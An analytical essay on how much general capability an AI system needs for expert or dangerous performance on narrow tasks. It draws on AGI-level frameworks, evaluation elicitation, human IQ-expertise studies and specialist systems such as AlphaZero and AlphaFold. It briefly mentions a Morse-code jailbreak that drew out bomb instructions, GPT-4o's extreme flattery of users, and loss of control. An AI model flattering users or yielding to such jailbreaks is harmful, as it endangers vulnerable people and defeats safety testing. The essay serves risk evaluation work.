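# How much general capability does expert performance on a specialised task require?

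## The question, and the difference between a threshold and a ceiling

General capability, in an AI system, is how well the system does across many unrelated tasks, and researchers usually sum it up in one score. Specialised performance is how well it does on one defined task or a narrow family of tasks, such as predicting the shape of a protein or finding a flaw in a piece of software. The two can differ widely. A chess engine beats every human player but can do nothing else. A large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it, can write an essay, a recipe or some code, with uneven results.

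The relationship between general capability and specialised skill matters most when the specialised task is dangerous. Nobody has time to test every AI system for every possible harm, so developers and regulators would like a shortcut, such as using general capability scores to choose the few systems that need close testing. This would work for finding software flaws if only systems that are good at nearly everything could do it as well as a professional. But if a system that is mediocre at most things can be expert at finding flaws, people who rely on general scores will miss it.

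*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article on the news site Transformer, argues that several of the dangers of AI don't depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost everything humans can. People disagree on what would count as AGI, but the bar is high on any definition, so anyone who doubts that AGI is near can easily dismiss the dangers as well. Yet a malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs a model with strong biological capabilities, and doesn't need it to write good essays. Other examples are large cyberattacks and helping a non-expert build a dirty bomb. Progress so far has been jagged, with models far ahead of people in some areas and well behind in others. If that continues, the article argues, the first society-scale harms should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere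 else. *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion piece in Live Science, is more sceptical at the outset but reaches a similar conclusion, that the systems to worry about are incomplete intelligences that act on narrow objectives.

Some of Transformer's evidence supports a weaker claim than this. As examples of harm already under way, the article cites the upheaval in the job market for translators and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose extreme flattery of its users may have played a part in several suicides. GPT-4o falls well short of AGI but has a great deal of general capability, so this example can show that harm doesn't require AGI, but not that it requires little general capability. Only the weapons and hacking cases bear on the second claim, and the article asserts those without working through them. It also concedes that loss of control, where AI systems escape human direction,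 requires AGI.

On the opposing view, some tasks require so much knowledge of the world that only a general system can do them. Computer scientists call such tasks AI-complete, a term Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with NP-complete problems, a class of hard problems in computing. A reader's comment under *An example of deadly nongeneral AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a task that looks narrow can become AI-complete. A user asks a narrow system to reduce the number of mercury atoms in a region of air and leave everything else as it was. The system cannot, because the mercury comes from a coal plant and any solution means changing the plant. The user then allows changes upstream, as long as they affect nothing important. To comply, the system has to know what is important, which takes knowledge of more or less everything.

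It is a good example, though it may be less comforting than it looks. The task is general because the user wants to avoid side effects. A user who means harm can often drop that condition, which may leave only the narrow version of the task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a position between these in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guess that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, was still less general at reasoning than a human child. They suggest that current systems may lack some component of general intelligence and make up for it with massive practice and memorisation, on tasks that sheer practice can solve. The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar argument in 2019. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he held that a benchmark (a standard set of test questions)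 measures skill, and that a system with enough training data can acquire skill without any general reasoning ability.

If that is right, the disagreement is about which dangerous tasks a system can learn through practice, and the answer will vary by task. Much depends on how much hidden work two unlike tasks share. A system that drafts good letters for a bank is surely close to being able to draft them for a hospital, but it is much less obvious how far it is from being able to run the bank.

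### Performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), distinguishes performance from generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does on a given task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. The paper combines the two in a grid, whose percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

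| Level of performance | Compared with people | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (spelling and grammar) | none |
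| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo (the board game Go) | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structure) | none |

The last column predates claims by some AI executives to have reached AGI, which Live Science calls contentious. The narrow column is less likely to date. It shows that a system can perform at the highest level with almost no generality. Such a system is a specialist system, meaning that it was built or trained for one domain and has little ability outside it.

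A general system is rated by the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so it can perform at a higher level on a few. Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of September 2023 "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics. They expect this unevenness to make some uses possible early. For example, they estimate that people can probably use AI as a consultant once they have either an "Expert" narrow system or an "Emerging" general one, because the general system may already be at Level 2 or 3 on the tasks that matter for that use. They add that the order in which a system acquires skills could affect safety, for example if it becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning.

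According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as binary, either narrow or general. That is a serious fault for the present question, because measuring how much general capability a task requires takes a scale with more than two levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use graded levels of generality instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Morris and colleagues also decline to say which tasks should count towards generality, or what share of them a system must master. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities to fill that gap, so that systems can be tested against it. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results on many benchmarks.

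*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence within a domain. In its example, a robotic lawn mower has plenty of autonomy but little of the other two. Autonomy affects how much harm a system can do, but it depends largely on what people allow the system to do on its own, and a system can be expert at a task while someone watches every step.

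### Expert level and dangerous level

Expert level means the performance of a practised human professional on the task, measured against a stated baseline. This is a looser standard than the grid's "Expert" row, which requires the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Dangerous level means the performance at which a system makes severe harm meaningfully more likely. It can be higher or lower than expert level, though people often talk as if the two were the same.

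An AI system can be dangerous at a level of capability well below an expert's. Nageswaran, in *Do humans know when to stop?*, repeats a point from a July 2026 Financial Times column by John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor. To replace a worker, an AI system has to be reliable close to 100% of the time over a wide range of tasks, but to be a large-scale danger in hacking it needs only a reasonable chance of success, say one in two. This is because attacks can be repeated. An attack that works half the time works at least once in five independent attempts about 97% of the time, and an attack that works once in a hundred attempts, aimed at ten thousand targets, should succeed about a hundred times.

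Machines are well suited to this kind of work because they are fast and cheap to copy. *Where AI Provides Value* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that AI can do some tasks in millions of places at once that people do well in only one place at a time, such as personalised advertising. But repetition only helps an attacker if a failed attempt sets them back little and a successful one is easy to recognise. Hacking often meets both conditions, while growing a pathogen in a laboratory meets neither very well, since each failure may waste weeks and the result may be hard to check.

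The dangerous level can also be above expert level, because some harms require more than one expert. According to a 2025 report by RAND, a US policy research organisation, cited in The Straits Times article *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, turning AI-generated knowledge into a working biological weapon still takes specialised expertise and the ability to carry out written instructions in a physical laboratory. A model that answers questions as well as a good virologist is therefore not enough, on its own, for a novice to make such a weapon.

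Breadth matters more when a harm takes several steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that several moderate abilities can support effective action inside a suitable workflow. In an invented five-step plan where every step must succeed, a system that manages each step 80% of the time completes the plan about one time in three. A system that is perfect at one step but manages each of the other four only 30% of the time completes it less than one time in a hundred. In this example, the generalist is about forty times as likely as the specialist to complete the plan.

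That comparison assumes that the system works alone. If a person can do the other four steps, the specialist system is more useful, as in Transformer's example of the malicious expert. Morris and colleagues likewise expect the risks from narrow systems to stem mostly from what people do with them. So how much capability is dangerous depends on the user. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts (2026), lists two worries under one heading, that AI could enable non-experts to create existing weapons and that it could help experts create novel ones. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does a task with an AI system than without it. A model may give a novice a lot of uplift and an expert none, or the reverse.

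### Threshold and ceiling

Let G be a system's general capability and S the specialised investment in it, meaning task-specific data, training, tools, search and human expertise. Let P(G, S) be the system's performance on the task, and E the level of performance we are interested in, whether expert or dangerous.

Two kinds of investment come up often. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data or tasks. A scaffold is the software around a model that splits up work, supplies tools and checks results. Anyone with the skill and the computers can fine-tune an open-weight model and build a scaffold for it, because its developer has published its parameters (the numbers set by training).

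The ceiling at a given G is the best performance that any feasible amount and kind of investment can produce:

C(G) = the maximum of P(G, S) over all feasible S.

The threshold for E is the least general capability whose ceiling gets there:

T(E) = the minimum G for which C(G) ≥ E.

The definitions require that more general capability never lowers the ceiling, which seems a safe assumption. The threshold is zero if investment alone can reach E, as in chess. If no combination of G and S can reach E, the task has no threshold for that level.

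The threshold depends on what investment is feasible. A government laboratory can make investments that a student cannot, so its threshold is at or below the student's. The threshold also changes over time, as people publish datasets or scaffolds that others had been unable to build.

Suppose an evaluator tests a range of models as their developers released them and takes the general capability of the least capable one that reaches E as the threshold. This estimate cannot be too low, and it will usually be too high. Released models come with some fixed amount of specialised investment, s, and P(G, s) can never exceed C(G) because the ceiling is a maximum over all feasible investment. The ceiling therefore reaches E at every G where the released models do, but it may also reach E at lower values of G, where nobody has yet made the necessary investment. A model's success shows that the threshold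 is at or below its general capability, but its failure shows very little unless the evaluator has tried everything that a determined user would try.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give some idea of the size of the error. They reviewed techniques applied to a model after its initial training, including tools, prompting methods and scaffolds, and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The survey is old by the standards of the field and involved no new experiments. Some of the techniques, such as better prompting, also help on many tasks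 at once and so raise G as well as S. Still, the survey suggests that a model trained with a fifth of the computation can often catch up on a given benchmark, at a price many people could afford.

Testers often put too little effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the best performance a model is capable of, and this accounts for part of the shortfall in a test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that models that fail with no tools or scaffold often succeed once the tester supplies them. On this view, a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test set-up unless it describes the elicitation used. An early example is DALL-E 2, an image generator that Morris and colleagues judged "Expert" in principle and perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought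 out its best work.

The weakness matters most for a rule-out, a conclusion from testing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) said that current tests were not yet sufficient for one. It mentioned a recent system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw that people discovered only after its release.

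### A toy example

Take a task scored in points, with E = 70. Suppose first that the two ingredients add, so P = G + S, and that S is at most 40. The ceiling at any G is then G + 40. It reaches 70 when G is 30, so the threshold is 30.

An evaluator who tests only released models will get a different threshold. Even a "general" model has had some specialised investment. *Large language models are general but not that general*, a piece published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how developers build simulated environments in which a model practises one narrow kind of task, such as using a web browser. If this investment is S = 10, released models score G + 10. The first to reach 70 has G = 60, so the evaluator reports a threshold of 60, which is twice the true figure. A model with G = 45 scores 55 in the test and looks harmless, but anyone who adds the remaining 30 points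 of investment can raise its score to 85.

Suppose instead that neither ingredient can substitute for the other, so the scarcer one sets the result: P = min(G, S). Let S go up to 100, because a limit of 40 would hold every system to 40 points and no threshold for 70 would exist. A system with G = 60 now scores 60 points, whether S is 60 or 100. The threshold for scoring 70 is G = 70, however large S is. Our evaluator does even worse here, because with S = 10, every model with G above 10 scores exactly 10, and general capability seems to have nothing to do with the task.

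Transformer's argument fits tasks where the ingredients' contributions roughly add up, while the belief in AI-complete tasks fits those where the scarcer ingredient limits performance. There is no reason why all dangerous tasks should be of the same kind, and a single task may well behave one way at low levels of performance and the other way near the top.

People who say that a task takes a certain level of intelligence often also mean that extra general capability adds nothing past that level, and that only data, tools and practice count from there on. Under this strong threshold claim, the ceiling C(G) is flat for every G above the threshold T(E). In both toy formulas, however, the ceiling keeps rising with G. When the ingredients add, for example, a system with G = 50 can reach 90 points, while a system at the threshold can reach only 70. The strong claim does hold for a task with a gate,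 where P = S for any system with G of at least 30 and P = 0 for all others. Following a written procedure might be like this, if a system either understands the manual or does not. If the strong claim were true of a dangerous task, a higher general score would not indicate greater danger among models past the gate, and an evaluator would do better to look at what each model had practised.

However, a flat stretch in the data does not prove the claim, because performance may have reached the task maximum, which is the best that any system could do on the task. In noughts and crosses against a careful opponent, the task maximum is a draw, so a superintelligence would do no better than a bright child. If the task maximum in the additive example is 80, the ceiling rises with G until G is 40, then stays at 80. Somebody who compared only models with G above 40 would see a flat line and might well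 conclude that general capability had stopped helping, when no better performance was possible. Systems can also reach the maximum score on a benchmark long before they reach the task maximum. For example, a perfect score on a test of fifty known software flaws is little evidence of how many unknown ones a system could find.

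## Human experts: how much intelligence does expertise take?

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether the strong threshold claim, that extra general capability adds nothing past a certain level, holds for people. They use IQ as the measure of general capability. An IQ test combines scores on several kinds of mental task into one number. The average is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Stewart-Williams writes in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* that there is a widespread view that the benefits of IQ level off at some point, most often put at 120. About one person in eleven scores higher than that. If this view is right, differences in achievement among those people must come from other things, such as effort, training or luck. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) name Gardner, MacKinnon and Renzulli among the researchers who have suggested such a threshold.

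The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson thought general ability mattered even less. He held that differences in skill mostly reflect years of deliberate practice, meaning sustained training aimed at improving performance. Practice builds task-specific mechanisms that "gradually circumvent the role of any basic general cognitive capacities", he wrote in a 2014 paper quoted in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016). For example, a strong chess player recognises a familiar kind of position where a beginner has to work everything out.

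People often confuse the threshold hypothesis with Ericsson's view. The threshold hypothesis says that top performance takes a fairly high IQ, but that above that level a higher IQ doesn't raise the performance a person can reach. Ericsson's view implies that the IQ threshold for expert performance is low for anyone who practises enough, and that IQ should predict a beginner's results much better than an expert's.

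### Differences within the top 1%

The best evidence against a plateau at 120 comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in the early 1970s. It has followed more than 5,000 gifted people in five cohorts (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*).

To find its participants, the project gave 13-year-olds the mathematics part of the SAT, a college entrance test for 16- to 18-year-olds. Very able 13-year-olds nearly all score close to full marks on a test meant for their own age, so such a test can't separate the best from the very good. Benbow and Lubinski (1993) report that about 2,000 of the pupils were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. The top 1% of the population on an IQ test begins at about 135, so if there were a plateau at 120, practically all of a group like this would be on it.

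Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, reviewed what had become of these adolescents and concluded that differences in ability within the top 1% still mattered decades later. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes a comparison of over 2,300 participants, divided into quarters by their combined mathematical and verbal SAT scores at age 13, which served as a measure of general intelligence. More than 25 years after the test, researchers counted who had earned a doctorate, published refereed work, obtained a patent or reached the top 5% of US incomes, and the top quarter did much better than the bottom quarter. According to Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, people at the 99.9th percentile were about five times as likely as those at the 99.1st to have published in a science or technology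 journal, and about three times as likely to have a patent.

Even the bottom quarter earned patents at a higher rate than the general population, in which about 1% of people ever get one. Lubinski and Benbow think a plateau appeared in earlier studies because the tests were too easy to distinguish among the very able, the samples were too small, the achievements measured were too common, or the follow-up was too short for careers to develop.

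Even extreme ability does not guarantee high achievement. The project also followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on either the mathematical or the verbal test. Of these, 44% earned a doctorate, 24% published a peer-reviewed paper and 15% obtained a patent, which is about fifteen times the normal rate for patents.

A reader's comment under the article by Stewart-Williams relays an objection from the writer Erik Hoel. He points out that 95% of the participants in a related study of gifted children had some form of accelerated education, so the study did not show the effects of ability alone. This objection is fair for comparisons between gifted children and everybody else, but weaker for comparisons among gifted children, unless the highest scorers also received the most help. Lubinski and Benbow say that the pattern persists among people with similar degrees from universities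 of similar standing. This partly answers the objection, but no such adjustment can account for an enthusiastic teacher or a well-connected parent.

A single score also leaves out much of what matters for a particular field. Of the participants, 563 also took tests of spatial ability, such as picturing how a shape would look from another side, and 160 of these had a patent or a refereed publication by the age of 48. Those with patents had been stronger in spatial than in verbal ability as adolescents, while those who published in the humanities and social sciences had shown the opposite pattern. SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the kind of achievement, and spatial ability for another 7.5%. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* concludes that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, while their pattern of strengths predicts the field they achieve it in.

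### Chess

Chess is useful for testing Ericsson's view because players have an objective measure of skill, the Elo rating, which is based on their tournament results. Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results. Chess skill had a correlation of 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that about 6% of the variation in chess skill goes along with fluid reasoning. The correlations with acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed were almost the same, between 0.22 and 0.25.

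That small average hides large differences between groups of players:

| Players | Correlation of fluid reasoning with chess skill | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | 6% |
| Under 18 | 0.32 | 10% |
| Adults | 0.11 | 1% |
| Without an official ranking | 0.32 | 10% |
| With an official ranking | 0.14 | 2% |

In 2018 the team corrected an error in how it had combined several measurements from the same players. In the correction to *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2018), the average fell slightly, to 0.22, and the results for acquired knowledge and processing speed were no longer statistically significant. The contrast between weaker and stronger players became a little sharper, with corrected values of 0.33 for unranked players and 0.10 for ranked players, according to Hambrick and colleagues.

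Reasoning ability predicted results less well among the better players, which appears to support Ericsson. But nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked ones were children. Skill was also measured by Elo rating for the ranked players and mostly by a written chess test for the rest. These data therefore can't separate the effects of skill, age and the change of measure on the correlation.

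Chess players score higher on cognitive tests than people who don't play. *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) found a gap of 0.49 standard deviations, equivalent to about seven points on an IQ scale. The study was a test of whether scientists might have high IQs only because universities choose students by test scores. Chess clubs don't choose members that way, yet the gap still appears, so selection by test scores cannot be the whole explanation. However, the finding doesn't show that intelligence makes people good at chess. Intelligent people may be more attracted to the game or less likely to give it up, and Hambrick and colleagues add that playing might itself improve the scores.

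The average IQ was 120.5 in the five chess studies that reported one, with a normal spread around it. If the scores were roughly symmetrical, about half of those players were below the supposed threshold of 120.

### Why a weak correlation can mislead

Intelligence may have been essential to becoming an expert even if it correlates only weakly with skill among experts. A correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample is similar on one of the two quantities, an effect called range restriction. Consider an imaginary group of twelve people, with two at each of six IQ levels. In each pair, one person has practised a little and the other a lot. Each person's skill equals their IQ, plus 40 points if they practised a lot.

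| IQ | Skill after a little practice | Skill after a lot of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 120 |
| 90 | 90 | 130 |
| 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 110 | 110 | 150 |
| 120 | 120 | 160 |
| 130 | 130 | 170 |

Across all twelve people, the correlation between IQ and skill is 0.65, and IQ accounts for 42% of the variation in skill. Now suppose that a club admits only people with an IQ of at least 120. Among its four members, the correlation is 0.24, and IQ accounts for 6% of the variation, the same share as in the chess studies. Each extra point of IQ still adds exactly one point of skill, inside the club and outside. But a psychologist who studied only the members would conclude that skill depends almost entirely on practice, even though every member needed a high IQ to join.

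In the real chess data, range restriction probably accounts for only a small part of the fall in the correlation from 0.33. IQ varied about as much in the chess studies that reported it as in the general population. The ratings of ranked players did vary less than usual, with a standard deviation of 148 points against 200 for the rating system as a whole, but the usual correction for this raises a correlation of 0.10 only to about 0.13. The differences in age and in the test used are more serious problems, and Ericsson may be right about chess.

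He seems to be wrong about most jobs. In a database of about 16,000 American workers described by Hambrick and colleagues, intelligence still correlated at 0.20 with supervisors' ratings among those with more than ten years' experience, or 0.29 after statistical correction. In a study of 1,474 soldiers in four jobs, from cook to tank crewman, the correlation between an aptitude test and practical tests of the work stayed near 0.4 throughout the first five years. Few of these people were elite performers, but many must have been practised professionals, which is enough to count as expert here.

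The difference may depend on how often a task presents something new. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that practice may make up for lower general ability in chess, but not in faster-changing activities such as sight-reading, which means playing a piece of music without having seen it before. In a study of pianists, practice accounted for 45% of the variation in sight-reading, and working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, accounted for another 7.4%. Working memory helped the most and least practised pianists about equally. By contrast, when 67 people with varying experience of geology mapped the rock structure of an area, spatial ability improved the maps only of those who knew little geology.

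### Experts with ordinary IQs

In 1986 Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker published a study of racetrack handicappers, people who judge horses' chances before a race. It has become the standard example of expertise without high intelligence. Hambrick and colleagues report that the 14 experts had an average IQ of 100.8 and the 16 non-experts 99.3, both almost exactly the population average.

Detterman and Spry reanalysed the data two years later. Among the experts, they found a correlation of 0.35 between IQ and success at picking the top horse, or 0.59 after correcting for unreliable measurement. Among the non-experts, the correlation was −0.25. On these numbers, experts with higher IQs tended to do better, so IQ may have mattered after all.

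The reanalysis is weak evidence because it covers only 14 people. The 95% margin of error around its correlation of 0.35 runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, which includes both no effect and a very strong one. If the reanalysis is right, it would be evidence that the ceiling on handicapping skill rises with IQ, but it wouldn't change Ceci and Liker's conclusion about the threshold. Fourteen people with an average IQ of about 100 had become experts, so the threshold for that level of skill can't be much above 100, whatever the correlation among them. Similarly, two small studies of elite players of Go, the East Asian board game, found average IQs of about 93, lower than in the comparison groups. The players had also had less schooling, which may have lowered their scores.

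University grades provide a larger sample. Hsu and Schombert, two physicists at the University of Oregon, analysed the records of its undergraduates from 2000 to 2004. SAT scores had a correlation of roughly 0.35 to 0.5 with grades in a student's main subject. Yet in most subjects, some of the students with the highest grades had SAT scores below the average for all test-takers. Hsu and Schombert suspect that these students made up the difference through hard work. Only a few subjects seemed to have a threshold, a score below which students hardly ever got high grades. Good grades fall short of expertise, but the result suggests that thresholds vary a great deal even between subjects at the same university.

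### Looking for the empty corner

The chess researchers measured how performance changes with ability on average. Hsu and Schombert were looking for a threshold, which requires knowing whether high performance ever occurs without high ability.

Jan Dul, a management researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, developed a method for this called necessary condition analysis. It starts with a scatter plot in which each dot is a person, with ability on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. If ability is necessary for high performance, the upper-left corner is empty, because nobody combines low ability with high performance. The analyst fits a line along the edge of that empty space. This line plays the same role as the ceiling C(G), since it marks the best performance anyone in the sample reached at each level of ability.

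Suppose that the IQs in a sample run from 80 to 140 and the performance scores from 0 to 100. The line rises from 40 points at an IQ of 80 to 100 points at an IQ of 120. It reaches 70 points at an IQ of 100, so nobody in this sample scored 70 with a lower IQ. Dul measures the strength of the condition by the share of the plot that is empty. The empty triangle is 40 IQ points wide and 60 performance points high, so its area is 1,200. The whole plot has an area of 60 × 100 = 6,000, so the effect size is 0.2.

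Maciej Karwowski, Dul and colleagues applied the method to intelligence and creativity in *Is Creativity without Intelligence Possible?* (2016). They used eight datasets with about 12,000 participants and several different tests of each ability. The corner of the plot for low intelligence and high creativity was consistently emptier than the rest, while many intelligent people scored low on creativity. The team concluded that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creativity. They found mixed evidence for a threshold in the older sense, a point where the correlation disappears. A common way to test creativity is to ask for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a brick, which is quite different from writing a good novel.

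The corner can also be empty because the sample includes too few people with low IQs. In a sample of 1,000, about 23 people have an IQ below 70. If a skill had nothing to do with IQ, each of them would have a one in a hundred chance of being in the top 1% for it, and the corner would be empty about four times in five. Later versions of the method check for this by shuffling the data at random and measuring how large an empty space appears by chance. But the check can't show what people of low ability would achieve with proper training. If schools and employers turn them away, the corner stays empty even if they could have done the work.

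### From people to machines

The human evidence fits no general rule well. For rare achievements in science, ability continues to matter far above an IQ of 120, while people of ordinary intelligence can become experts in some other skills. The evidence also reveals less than it seems to about the ceiling, meaning the best performance people of a given ability could reach. For example, the study of gifted adolescents measured how often people got patents, not how good a patent they could produce at best. The results would look the same if more able people had the same ceiling but reached it more often or sooner. Finding the ceiling would require giving people of different ability all the practice and teaching that could help them, which would take longer than a human lifetime.

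Intelligence helps people most clearly while they are learning. Hambrick and colleagues cite an average correlation of about 0.5 between cognitive tests and performance in job training, much higher than the figures for experienced workers. A person who learns twice as fast will be well ahead after ten years. A program that learns slowly may only need more data and computing time, which its developer can often buy. Spending more on training may therefore make up for some of the intelligence that people seem to need. This is a large part of why the human results transfer so poorly to machines.

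Human abilities also tend to go together. People who reason well tend to have good working memories and quick reactions, so a high IQ is informative about many skills that haven't been tested. A program's abilities can be much narrower, because a developer can train it on protein structures and nothing else, which is impossible with a child. Researchers can't assume from the human case that the abilities of language models go together in the same way, so they have to measure it.

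The studies above, including the one of handicappers, can't show how well a system would perform if it were much less general than any of their subjects but had practised far more. The data are range-restricted, because all the subjects came from a narrow band of general capability. A person with an IQ of 100 is ordinary only by comparison with other people. He can hold a conversation, find his way to the track, notice that a horse is limping and learn from a friend's mistake. He is very general by the standards of most machines, and every subject in these studies was at least roughly as general.

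The statistical traps do carry over to AI. An evaluator who compares only the leading models has the same problem as the psychologist at the club. The models' general scores may be so close together that they hardly predict which model is best at finding software flaws, even though general capability could be what made all of them good at it.

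## Programs that are expert at one thing: chess, protein structure and mathematics

Unlike human experts, some game programs play far above expert level with almost no general capability. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but grandmasters had helped design how it evaluated positions, so one could object that it relied on their intelligence. Later programs learned chess without that help, so they are better evidence that expert performance requires little general capability.

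### Chess

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that starts with random moves and learns by playing against itself. Its core is a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

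The outputs of an untrained network are worthless, but a search can improve on them. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that have a high probability, lead to promising positions or have had few visits so far. The share of visits that each move receives, π, is usually a better guide than p, because it reflects what happens several moves later. At the end of the game the program also has the result, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce its error:

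error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search visits them 120, 600 and 80 times. Their shares of the visits are 15%, 75% and 10%. The middle term of the formula is 1.17, and it would fall to 0.73 if the network's probabilities matched these shares. Training therefore shifts probability towards the second move. The next search starts from a better network and gives better shares, which improve the network again.

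AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating games at the same time. A single chip would have needed about five years. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none.

Stockfish has since gained a neural network of its own and is ahead again. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from an April 2026 list of chess engines, with Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method, at 3,444.

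AlphaZero's method worked for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with almost no changes, and *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. Only the method is general, though, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. Superhuman chess therefore requires no general capability.

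AlphaZero learned chess without human games or opening books, but it had the rules. These are a large advantage because they let a program work out, instantly and without error, where any sequence of moves leads and who has won. Few tasks outside games let a program predict the results of its actions so quickly and reliably.

A program can reach expert level without searching ahead during play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on chess alone. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At a twentieth of a second each, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 24 years. The largest network had 270 million parameters, which is small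 for a language model. It learned to predict Stockfish's estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level.

The chess program can't have played its games from memory, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.3% of their starting positions were in that data.

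Against other programs, the same network was rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings among humans and among programs may not be comparable, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish the network's occasional blunders more severely. When several moves all looked winning, the network could switch between them and fail to win, so the team used Stockfish to confirm that the moves were winning and choose one. The approach also depends on an existing strong chess program, and Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to become much better than that program.

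Specialised design can still improve on it. The Leela team adapted the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) to chess, and according to Ruoss and colleagues, these networks play better at a similar size and need less computation.

General models were far behind. In the same study, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 66.5% of the puzzles and had a rating of 1,755 against programs. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no language model was known to have reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. It names OpenAI's o3, which won an exhibition tournament for AI models in 2025, as the best reasoning model at chess. Specialist systems have led in chess for almost three decades, a gap that has lasted longer than most, perhaps partly because nobody needs a language model to be good at chess when any model with access to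 a computer can run Stockfish.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 contest on structures that had not yet been published, its median score was about 92 out of 100. A score of around 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement.

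AlphaFold had much more help than AlphaZero. It searches large databases of protein sequences from many species for relatives of the protein it is modelling, and these contain clues about the protein's shape. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one requires a compensating change in the other. The developers also trained AlphaFold on well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades.

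Finally, they built some geometry into the network. Part of the network compares amino acids in threes, because if one is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first and third can't be far apart. Another part treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that it can move and turn in space. Rotating the whole protein doesn't change the prediction, so the network doesn't have to relearn the same shape from every angle.

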